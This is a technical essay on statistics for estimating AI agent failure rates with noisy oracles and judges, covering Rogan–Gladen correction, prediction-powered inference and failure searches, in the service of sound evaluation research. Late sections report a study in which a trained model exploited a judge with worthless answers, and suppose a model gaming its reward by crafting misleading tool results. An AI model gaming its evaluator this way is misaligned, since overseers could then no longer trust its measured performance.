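Let *θ* be the share of runs in which the agent really failed, and write Se for the oracle's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. A run can enter the count in two ways. Either the agent fails and the oracle marks it, in a share Se·θ of all runs, or the agent does well and the oracle marks it anyway, in a share (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). The apparent failure rate *p* is the sum:

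p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of 10,000 runs, and the oracle has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The oracle marks 180 of the 200 real failures. It also marks 5% of the 9,800 runs without a failure, which adds 490 false failures. The tester therefore reports 670 failures, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the real rate. The precision is 27%, meaning that 27% of the reported failures are real. An agent that never failed would still have about 500 reported failures.

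Perfect sensitivity would add only 20 real failures to the list and raise precision to just 29%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false failures to 98 and raise precision to 65%.

Oracle errors also make agents look more alike. If a second agent fails in 4% of its runs, the oracle marks 360 real failures and 480 sound runs, an apparent rate of 8.4%. This agent fails twice as often as the first but has only 1.25 times as many reported failures. Rearranging the formula shows why:

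p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where J = Se + Sp − 1

Here *p* is 5% plus 0.85 times the real failure rate, so it includes the same 5% for both agents. *J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to failure.

If an agent fails often enough, the count is too low instead. The two kinds of error cancel when *θ* equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is one third for this oracle. Above that rate, the oracle misses more failures than it falsely reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for judges that grade answers. They count successes rather than failures, but the algebra is the same with the labels swapped.

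### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the real rate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test for a rare disease also flags many healthy people. The correction gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2% for the first agent and (0.084 − 0.05)/0.85 = 4% for the second.

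The correction is fragile when failures are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. Suppose the oracle's specificity is really 94%. It then marks 768 runs as failures, 588 of them sound. A tester who believes the specificity is 95% computes (0.0768 − 0.05)/0.85, or 3.2%, instead of 2%. If the specificity is really 95%, assuming 94% gives 0.8%, and assuming 93% gives a negative rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the sensitivity is really 89% and the tester assumes 90%, the corrected rate is 1.98%. In general, a small error in specificity shifts the result (1 − *θ*)/*θ* times as far as an equal error in sensitivity, or 49 times as far when *θ* is 2%.

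A few invalid tests can cause a one-point error in specificity. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs are on tasks that nobody can do, and the oracle fails all of them. If the tester measured specificity only on valid tests, the measured value is still 95%, but across the whole batch the oracle now wrongly fails about 6% of the runs in which the agent was not at fault. The corrected rate is then 3.1%. The tester can avoid this error by keeping invalid tests in the calibration set and labelling those runs "not the agent's failure".

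### How many labelled runs the correction needs

Usually the tester has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, treating people's labels as correct. Let *n* be the number of runs with only a verdict, *m*₁ the number of calibration runs that really failed, and *m*₀ the number that were sound. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

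The first term comes from random variation in the batch, and the other two come from random variation in the calibration set. A rough 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

For small samples they use an adjustment that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel derived in 2014. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of calibration runs, and about two marked and two unmarked runs to the batch, then recomputes everything. It also shifts the centre of the interval by

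2 · 1.96² · [ θ·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

Suppose people label 220 runs. The oracle marks 18 of the 20 that failed and passes 190 of the 200 that were sound. For the batch with 670 marks, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 5.3%, so the tester cannot rule out an agent that never fails. With ten times as many labels and the same error rates, the interval runs from 0.7% to 3.2%, or about 70 to 320 failures in 10,000 runs. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the oracle's specificity, so even unlimited unlabelled runs would narrow the interval by only about a tenth.

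These examples have ten sound runs for every failed one, which is close to the best ratio. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when *m*₀/*m*₁ is about (1/p − 1)·√((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)), or 9.8 here. Failed runs are harder to collect, because at a failure rate of 2% people would have to read about 10,000 random runs to find 200 failures. Taking failures only from the runs the oracle marked would leave out every failure it missed, so the estimated sensitivity would always be 100%.

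The variance formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is often doubtful for agents. A faulty task checker can mark every successful run of its task as a failure. Labelling 200 runs from only ten tasks may therefore provide much less information about the oracle than labelling 200 runs from different tasks, and the real interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

A correction based on few labels can be worse than no correction. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by how often people preferred their answers, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge's raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking exactly in 86% of random splits of the data. After a correction based on 10% of the labels, the figure fell to 46%. When they used 40% of the labels for calibration, the corrected verdicts reproduced the ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts.

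### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the oracle's error rates. But if people label a random sample of the same runs, their labels also provide a direct estimate of the failure rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the oracle overstates the failure rate on the labelled runs and subtracts that from the apparent rate of the whole batch.

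Suppose people label 2,000 random runs and find 40 failures, while the oracle marks 134 of the same runs as failures. The oracle overcounts by 94 runs, so its failure rate of 6.7% is 4.7 percentage points too high. Subtracting those points gives the correct rate of 2%, without the tester having to estimate the oracle's sensitivity or specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the verdicts only to adjust them:

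θ = h + λ(p − p_cal)

Here *h* is the failure rate that people found in the labelled runs, *p*_cal is the oracle's apparent rate on those runs, and *λ* sets how much weight the verdicts get. Suppose the labelled sample contained 44 failures and 150 marked runs. Then *h* is 2.2%, but the oracle marked 7.5% of the sample and 6.7% of the batch, so failures are probably slightly more common in the sample than in the batch. With *λ* = 0.22, the estimate becomes 2.2 + 0.22 × (6.7 − 7.5), or about 2.0%. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the oracle, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI.

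*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and the best value of *λ*, which is 0.22 in this example. The table applies its formulas to 10,000 runs with only oracle verdicts and 2,000 more with both verdicts and human labels, using the same oracle as before. The margins are half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

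| Method | Margin if 2% of runs fail | Margin if 30% fail | What must be the same in labelled and unlabelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.61 | 2.01 | Failure rate |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.27 | 1.65 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| PPI | 1.09 | 1.44 | The oracle's average overcount |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 1.28 | Failure rate, sensitivity and specificity |

When 30% of runs fail, every method that uses the oracle beats the human labels alone. When 2% fail, Rogan–Gladen and PPI do worse than the human labels alone, and PPI++ improves on them by only about a tenth. At that failure rate, the oracle's verdicts contain so many false failures that they add little information about the rate.

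Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of verdicts. With this oracle, it does so only if the real failure rate is between about 8% and 87%. At a 2% failure rate, specificity would have to be at least about 98.6%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that also compares answers.

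With poor judges, the methods give intervals of very different widths. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using 40 to 50 labels per comparison. Their 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *J*, which was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges.

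The Rogan–Gladen correction works better than PPI when the labelled runs have a different failure rate from the batch. Testers may build calibration sets with equal numbers of failures and sound runs to study both kinds of error. On such a set, this oracle marks 47.5% of runs as failures, which is 2.5 points too low. PPI would add 2.5 points to the batch's 6.7% and give 9.2%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set and the test set differed only in how often the answers were right.

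### Error rates known only within bounds

Sometimes a tester knows only that specificity is between, say, 94% and 96%. If sensitivity is 90%, an apparent rate of 6.7% then means a real rate between 0.8% and 3.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with the labels to get a single estimate.

Their method looks for the values of *θ*, Se and Sp that make the data most probable, while keeping Se and Sp within their bounds. A labelled run contributes the probability of its combination of label and verdict. For example, a missed failure has probability *θ*(1 − Se), and a false failure has probability (1 − *θ*)(1 − Sp). An unlabelled run contributes *p* if the oracle marked it and 1 − *p* if it did not. The bounds prevent a few unlucky labels from pushing the error rates to implausible values. Without them, the method is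 ordinary maximum likelihood, which Chen and colleagues show is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues compute them from the same labels, as 75% credible intervals. If the oracle marked 10 of 200 sound runs as failures, the method would restrict its rate of false marks to between about 3.7% and 7.3%. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the labels twice, though it worked in their experiments, which estimated how often a model misclassified toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. Splitting the data by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

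Wrong bounds can leave a bias that does not disappear as the data grow. Shen and colleagues analyse this bias when the tester fixes both error rates at exact values. A small mistake in specificity again matters (1 − θ)/θ times as much as one in sensitivity. With enough labels, the method without bounds becomes the better choice. When failures are rare, a tester should therefore use a tight bound on specificity only with good evidence for it.

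### Calibrating on one agent and testing another

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the oracle's error rates, but a tester can measure them once and reuse them for every new agent only if the oracle makes mistakes equally often on all of them. There is good reason to doubt that it does. For example, the program that requires a refund call to return "success" fails the careful agent but passes one that retries and pays twice, so its error rates depend on how an agent handles timeouts.

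Suppose people calibrate the oracle on agent B, which fails in 4% of runs, and find the usual 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Agent A fails in only 2% of runs, but its careful habits cause more false alarms, so specificity on its runs is 92%. The oracle marks 964 of A's 10,000 runs as failures. Corrected with B's error rates, A appears to fail in 5.5% of runs, which is more than B's 4% even though A actually fails half as often.

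Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general formula for this bias:

bias = [ θ_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B

In the example it is 0.98 × 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5 points. Dividing by *J* makes the bias larger for a poor oracle.

Fiedler also shows this with real data, though for single answers rather than agent runs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction, calibrated only on Qwen's answers, put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

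Labelling answers from both models removed the confident wrong result, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, also with labels from both models, put Gemma 15 points ahead, the right direction but three times the real gap. PPI++ also needs these labels. Fiedler proves that if the labels come from another model with a different accuracy, the only value of *λ* that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

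Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in *J* between the models, with a confidence interval, as a warning sign. However, a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal. Two agents can also have the same *J* but different specificities. An oracle with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on one agent, and 93% and 92% on the other, has a *J* of 0.85 on both. Reusing the first agent's error rates would still add about 3.5 points to the second agent's estimated failure rate. When failures are rare, it is better to compare the specificities than *J*.

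### What a review of the marked runs can show

Testers often skip calibration and read the runs that the oracle marked. In the example, people who read all 670 would find 180 real failures. That count is exact, needs no correction, and also gives the oracle's precision. If they read only a random 100 and found 27 real failures, they could estimate that the full list contains roughly 120 to 240.

They would learn almost nothing about missed failures. Each of the three batches in this table has 10,000 runs, 670 marks and 180 real failures among the marks.

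| Real failures in the batch | Missed by the oracle | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 90% | 95.0% |
| 400 | 220 | 45% | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 820 | 18% | 94.6% |

Someone who reads only the marked runs cannot tell these batches apart. The review shows that the agent failed in at least 1.8% of runs, but the real rate could be several times higher. Specificity hardly varies in the table, so the review gives a fairly good estimate of it as long as failures are uncommon.

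Precision also depends on the agent's failure rate. The same oracle has a precision of 43% for the second agent, whose real failure rate is 4%. A tester who assumed a precision of 27% for that agent's 840 marked runs would expect about 226 real failures instead of the actual 360.

To estimate the missed failures, people have to read some unmarked runs too. If *u* is the share of unmarked runs that are really failures, then

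θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × u

The formulas of Chen and colleagues give *u* = θ(1 − Se)/(1 − p), which is about 0.2% in the example. If people read 300 random unmarked runs, they will find no failure about half the time. In that case, they can say with 95% confidence that *u* is below 1%, which means that the oracle missed at most about 93 failures and its sensitivity is at least 66%.

For a single batch, this can be a much better use of labels than a separate calibration set. With 2,200 labels, people could read all 670 marked runs and 1,530 random unmarked ones. If they found three failures among the unmarked runs they read, the 95% interval for the total number of missed failures would be about 4 to 53. The batch would then contain between 184 and 233 real failures, or 1.8% to 2.3%. The Rogan–Gladen interval from the same number of labels was 0.7% to 3.2%. The comparison is slightly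 unfair to Rogan–Gladen, which estimates the agent's underlying failure rate. Chance would leave that rate uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points even if people read all 10,000 runs, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference.

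## Why a search collects oracle errors

The estimates so far assume that the tester collects runs without looking at the verdicts. A failure search keeps a run because the oracle marked it, and this selection favours the oracle's mistakes even when the search is blind. Take an oracle with a false-failure rate of 2%, meaning that it marks 2% of sound runs as failures. If the agent makes 100 runs on a task and handles all of them correctly, and the oracle errs independently on each, the probability of at least one false failure is

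1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Even for an agent that never fails, a tester who tried 100 configurations per task would report that the search "found a failure" on 87% of tasks.

### Stopping at the first mark

Now suppose that each configuration has a 0.5% chance of causing a real failure. The oracle's sensitivity is 90%, and its false-failure rate is still 2%. The search tries up to 100 configurations per task and stops at the first one the oracle marks as a failure.

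One try produces a correctly marked failure with probability *a* = 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.45%. It produces a mark of either kind with probability *s* = 0.45% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%. Within *N* tries, therefore:

P(the search reports a failure) = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

P(the reported failure is real) = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

With 100 tries, the search reports a failure on 92% of tasks but has found a real one on only 17%. Iyengar (2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*) proves the second formula for systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. The factor a/s is the precision of a mark, 18% here, and more tries cannot raise it. With 1,000 tries, the search reports a failure on almost every task, and 18% of those failures are real.

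If the search instead makes all 100 tries and someone checks every mark, it finds a real failure on 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰⁰ = 36% of tasks. With the same oracle, this is more than twice as many as when the search stops at the first mark, because a false failure no longer ends the search before a real one turns up. However, it takes 100 runs per task instead of an average of 38, and someone has to check about 2.4 marks per task. Checking each mark as it appears and stopping at the first confirmed failure also reaches 36%, with about 81 runs and two checks per task.

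The share of tasks with a reported failure is also a poor way to compare agents. If developers make this agent ten times more reliable, so that 0.05% of configurations cause a real failure, the share falls only from 92% to 87%. Lowering the oracle's false-failure rate to 0.1% for the original agent would reduce the share much more, to 42%, and the reported failure would be real on 35% of all tasks.

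### The mirror image: searching for correct answers

Much of the theory comes from the opposite kind of search, in which a program generates solutions to a task until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests. That search collects wrong solutions that pass, which are failures the oracle missed. It therefore depends mainly on the oracle's sensitivity, whereas a search for failures depends mainly on the oracle's specificity.

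Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that resampling cannot make the check less likely to pass a wrong solution. They generated 200 solutions per task for HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, accepted those that passed its standard tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger test suite. Solutions accepted on later attempts were more likely to be wrong. Each attempt is independent of the ones before, but easy tasks get solved within a few attempts. The tasks that remain are mostly hard, and a passing solution to a hard task is more often wrong.

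Their model of this divides tasks into easy and hard. With values taken from Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The check passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their formulas then imply that 16% of the solutions accepted at the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% at the second and 58% at the third.

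The same sorting happens in a failure search. Suppose we use the oracle from the main example, and the agent fails in 10% of runs on half the tasks and never fails on the other half. A mark on the first try is a real failure 70% of the time. If a task has gone 20 tries without a mark, the next mark is real 38% of the time, and after 50 tries only 4% of the time. In this example, a mark that took a long search to find is more likely to be an oracle error than a real failure, even though it may look like an especially subtle one.

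Stroebl and colleagues conclude that stopping within ten attempts is often best. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. That advice doesn't apply to failure searches, because resampling submits a single answer, while a failure search can keep every mark for a person to check.

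### Random and persistent errors

The calculations above assume that the oracle errs independently on each run. This is true of some errors, as when a judge that samples its verdict may flag a sound run as a failure once and pass it the next time. Other errors persist across runs. The checker that requires a refund call to return "success", for example, fails the careful agent every time.

Iyengar describes both with one quantity, the probability *q* that a single verdict marks a given run as a failure. If *q* is 2% for every sound run, taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the false-failure rate to 0.12%. If missed failures are random too, sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%, and precision in the main example rises from 18% to 80%. If *q* is instead 1 for 2% of sound runs and 0 for the rest, the average is the same, but the false-failure rate stays at 2% however many verdicts the tester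 takes. For values of *q* between 0 and 1, repetition can even make a false failure more likely. For a sound run with *q* = 0.7, a majority of three raises the chance from 70% to 78%.

Real judges make both kinds of error. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and drew the verdict for each call from a randomly chosen model. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls reduced that rate by a quarter. Using several different judges therefore may not prevent persistent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges of harmful content.

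Rerunning the agent, as opposed to repeating the verdict on the same run, can favour false failures over real ones. Suppose a configuration makes the agent fail half the time, and the oracle detects 90% of those failures. The chance that three new runs are all marked as failures is 0.45³, or about 9%. If the oracle has a persistent error that makes it mark correct behaviour as a failure, it will mark all three new runs, provided the agent behaves correctly each time. A tester who kept only failures that reproduced every time would therefore discard most of the real ones and keep the false one.

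### What guidance adds

Random errors give a guided search little to follow, since the next run nearby will probably pass. Persistent errors reward it every time.

We can see the effect by dividing the configurations of the main example into 100 equal groups. In one group, the agent is always right but the oracle always marks its runs as failures. In another, the agent fails half the time and the oracle catches 90% of the failures. In the other 98, the agent is always right. Outside the first group, the oracle also marks 1% of correct runs as failures at random. Across all groups, the real failure rate is still 0.5% and the false-failure rate is still about 2%. The table gives the expected number of marks in a search with three rounds.

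| Round | Runs | Marks from the persistent error | Marks from random errors | Real failures marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run in each group | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Ten runs in each group marked in the first round | about 24 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 runs in the group with the most marks | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second round cuts random errors from 40% of the marks to 1%, but the persistent error grows from 41% to 82%, and precision falls from 18% to 17%. In the third round, the search uses its whole budget on the persistent error, because it ranks a group that is marked every time above one that is marked 45% of the time.

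Few tools would search this greedily. ProbeAgent, for example, counts distinct kinds of failure and limits its follow-up attempts, so a single persistent oracle error can't fill the list. That error can still use up runs, and an oracle with 20 different persistent errors could add 20 entries.

Research on evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a solution and keeps the better version, gives more reason for optimism about random errors. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes algorithms that score each solution once from those that rescore it at every comparison. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows that simple algorithms can cope with a constant fraction of wrong scores, provided they do not rescore. A solution that wrongly got a high score usually has a slightly altered version whose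 true score is that high, so the search soon recovers. Rescoring gives a good solution more chances to receive a wrongly low score and be replaced.

This result concerns whether the search eventually reaches a good solution. A failure search also reports what it collected along the way, so a false failure may stay on the list even after the search recovers from it. If the errors are persistent, there may be no real failure nearby for the search to find. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that when a checker guides every step in writing an answer, errors that seem harmless can build up until the whole procedure fails.

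### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Choosing the most extreme result can exaggerate the failure rate even with a perfect oracle. Suppose the agent fails in 5% of runs under each of 100 configurations, and the tester makes ten runs under each. There is a 69% chance that at least one configuration shows three or more failures. The tester may then report a "worst case" with a failure rate of 30% or more, although all the configurations are equally hard.

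James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

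Fresh runs solve the problem for the 100 configurations, because ten new runs under the supposed worst one will show a failure rate of about 5% on average. They don't correct for a persistent oracle error, which raises the new estimate as much as the old one.

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. All four can occur in a failure search, where the target is the oracle's mark and the goal is to find real failures.

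The *regressional* variant is selection for noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, high values of the measure tend to include high errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. The 18% precision in the main example is the result of such a correction, and it is accurate as long as the error rates used to calculate it are accurate.

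In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A judge may be accurate on ordinary customer conversations, but a search can produce a customer who changes their mind six times while every tool responds late. Perhaps nobody has tested the judge on anything similar.

The *causal* variant occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, a search might delay the refund ledger so that the checker reads it before the payment appears. The customer gets the money, but the checker finds no refund and records a failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler case. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

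The *adversarial* variant involves someone with a goal of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A language model that writes the configurations and is rewarded for each mark has a similar incentive, and could learn to write tool results that make a sound run look suspicious to the judge.

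The damage from selection depends on the size of the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as the true value plus an error. With normally distributed errors, selecting high scores still helps, but with diminishing returns. If the errors have a heavier power-law tail than the true values, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the true value.

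A search for the lowest margin could select oracle errors over real failures. Under the $40 refund limit, a double refund of $80 has a margin of −40. If one configuration makes the refund tool report amounts in cents and the oracle reads them as dollars, a correct $40 refund appears to be $4,000 and has a margin of −3,960. The search will rank this unit error ahead of any real double refund.

### Why earlier error rates stop applying

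An oracle's error rates measured on random runs don't carry over to the runs a search returns, because they are averages over configurations and the search changes how often each configuration appears. In the three-round example, the oracle stays the same, but its specificity falls from 98% in the first round to about 54% in the second and zero in the third. Correcting the second round's results with the original rates would give a failure rate of about 55%, when the agent actually failed in 9% of those runs.

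Sensitivity also changes. If the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure, nothing steers the search back to the configurations that cause it. The collected runs will then contain few such failures, so the oracle's sensitivity will be higher on those runs than in general.

Average error rates can mislead even when the search is unguided. With error rates pooled across GPQA questions, Iyengar's formulas predict that using nine judge calls instead of one would raise the share of correct submissions by 10.0 percentage points when there are 64 candidates. The actual gain was 4.8 points. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, and using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

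For oracles that give a score, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what happens as selection becomes very strict. At any threshold, the oracle marks some share of the real failures and some share of the sound runs. Let *L* be the ratio of the first share to the second at the strictest thresholds, and *π* the real failure rate. Precision then approaches

Lπ / (Lπ + 1 − π)

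The limit is the same whether the search keeps only runs above a very strict threshold or takes the most extreme run from a very large number. In the main example, with *π* = 0.5%, the ratio is 0.9/0.02 = 45 and precision is 18%. For precision to reach 90%, the most extreme scores would have to be about 1,800 times as common among real failures as among sound runs.

An ordinary accuracy test reveals little about *L*, because it contains few extreme scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the results of a small search are compatible with anything from zero to perfect accuracy in a very large one. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, two models of different sizes were equally good at picking correct answers from a few samples, but their accuracy differed when they picked from more. Likewise, high precision among a search's first 50 marks does not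 establish that the next 5,000 will be as good. The tester needs labels for a random sample of the runs that the search returned, including the late ones.

### When real failures are easier to reach

Guidance can lead to real failures as well as to oracle errors, and the balance depends on which are easier to reach. Suppose guidance makes real marks *g* times as frequent and false marks *h* times as frequent as in a blind search. The main example would then produce about 0.45*g* real marks and 1.99*h* false ones in 100 runs. Precision, which is 18% in a blind search, would rise to 69% if *g* were ten times *h* and fall to 2% if *h* were ten times *g*.

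A search can be worthwhile even when precision falls. With *g* = 10 and *h* = 20, precision drops to 10%, but 100 runs contain 4.5 real marks instead of 0.45. Someone has to read about 44 marks to find them. This tradeoff makes sense if runs take a lot of time or compute and marks are easy to check, but not if the reverse is true.

Both real failures and oracle errors can be easy for a search to reach. An agent that retries blindly after one tool times out will probably do the same with other tools, so finding one failure leads to more. A fault in the oracle can also affect many configurations, and triggering it takes only a correct run, which a good agent nearly always produces. A search can also easily make a task impossible. If it keeps lengthening a tool's delay, it may first find double refunds and then reach a point where the tool never responds. If the oracle still requires a refund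 there, it marks every run as a failure. As developers fix the agent's real failures, those become harder to find, while the oracle's errors remain as easy to find as before.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers some evidence that it matters how often a model reaches an oracle error, though the evidence comes from training rather than failure search. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge's approval as its only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone "{". For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

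This partly supports the case for guidance, because flaws that the model hardly ever reached did no harm. Before the researchers deliberately made the worthless answers more common, the model gave only 19 of them in 174,760 responses, and control runs without that change showed no exploitation. In four runs, the researchers set up the task so that the judge accepted the more common worthless answer less often than the rarer one. The model exploited the more common answer first each time, but in three of the four runs it had switched to the more readily accepted answer by the end. The comparison is loose, since a failure search changes the environment and leaves the model alone, but a guided search could plausibly begin with common real failures and drift towards whatever the oracle marks most reliably.

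Guidance works much better once someone fixes the oracle's persistent errors. In the three-round example, suppose a person checks the first round's marks, recognises the persistent error and corrects the oracle before the second round. The second round then yields about 2.0 real marks and 0.1 false ones, a precision of 94%, compared with 31% for the corrected oracle without guidance.

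## How verdicts compare with human labels

The error rates in the examples so far were invented. Several studies have measured real error rates outside of a search, by having people label runs that an oracle also judged. The results vary widely. One judge missed more than nine in ten failures, while another agreed with people in 98% of cases.

### Four oracles on the same customer-service runs

Im's 2,160 runs cover 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents. Im scored every run with the benchmark's task checker, a GPT-4.1-mini judge, the same judge given the policy document, and a simple "write check" for missing or unexpected database changes. Two people, one of them Im, then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any oracle's verdict. For each run they decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and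 whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted these 120 runs to represent the full set and gave them to a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table converts the weighted results for the first question into error rates. By that standard, the agents failed in about 43% of runs. The rates are rough because they are based on only 120 labelled runs.

| Oracle | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
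|---|---|---|---|
| Task checker | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| Write check | 50% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 8% | 97% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with the policy | 100% | 26% | 51% |

The small judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to failure (Youden's *J* is about 0.04), yet its two calls per run agreed 98.2% of the time. That consistency doesn't show accuracy, because a judge that passed every run without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time. The small judge passed nearly every run, including 929 of the 1,007 that the task checker failed. It agreed with the checker on 56.2% of all runs, compared with 53.4% for a judge that passed everything.

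The judge did worst on forbidden writes, where the agent changed the database when it should have refused. People confirmed 11 among the 120 runs. The judge passed all 11, or 10 when it received the full transcripts, and adding the policy document did not help. The write check caught all 11, but this is partly by definition, since a run counted as a forbidden write only if the database changed in a task that called for no change. A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The task checker marked 40 of these as failures, the write check 24 and the small judge 8. In most of the runs that the write check missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

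GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the small judge, marking 34 of the 53 as failures, though it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy document, it caught all 11 and marked 51 of the 53 as failures. But it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct on every question, compared with 11 without the document. Such a strict judge would be nearly useless in a search for rare failures, because with 26% specificity and a failure rate of 2%, fewer than 3% of the runs it marked as failures would be real failures.

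### Raw agreement and Cohen's κ

Many papers report only how often an oracle and people agree. If most runs are sound, an oracle can score well on this measure by rarely marking anything. *Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the oracle and the person labeled independently, each at their usual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

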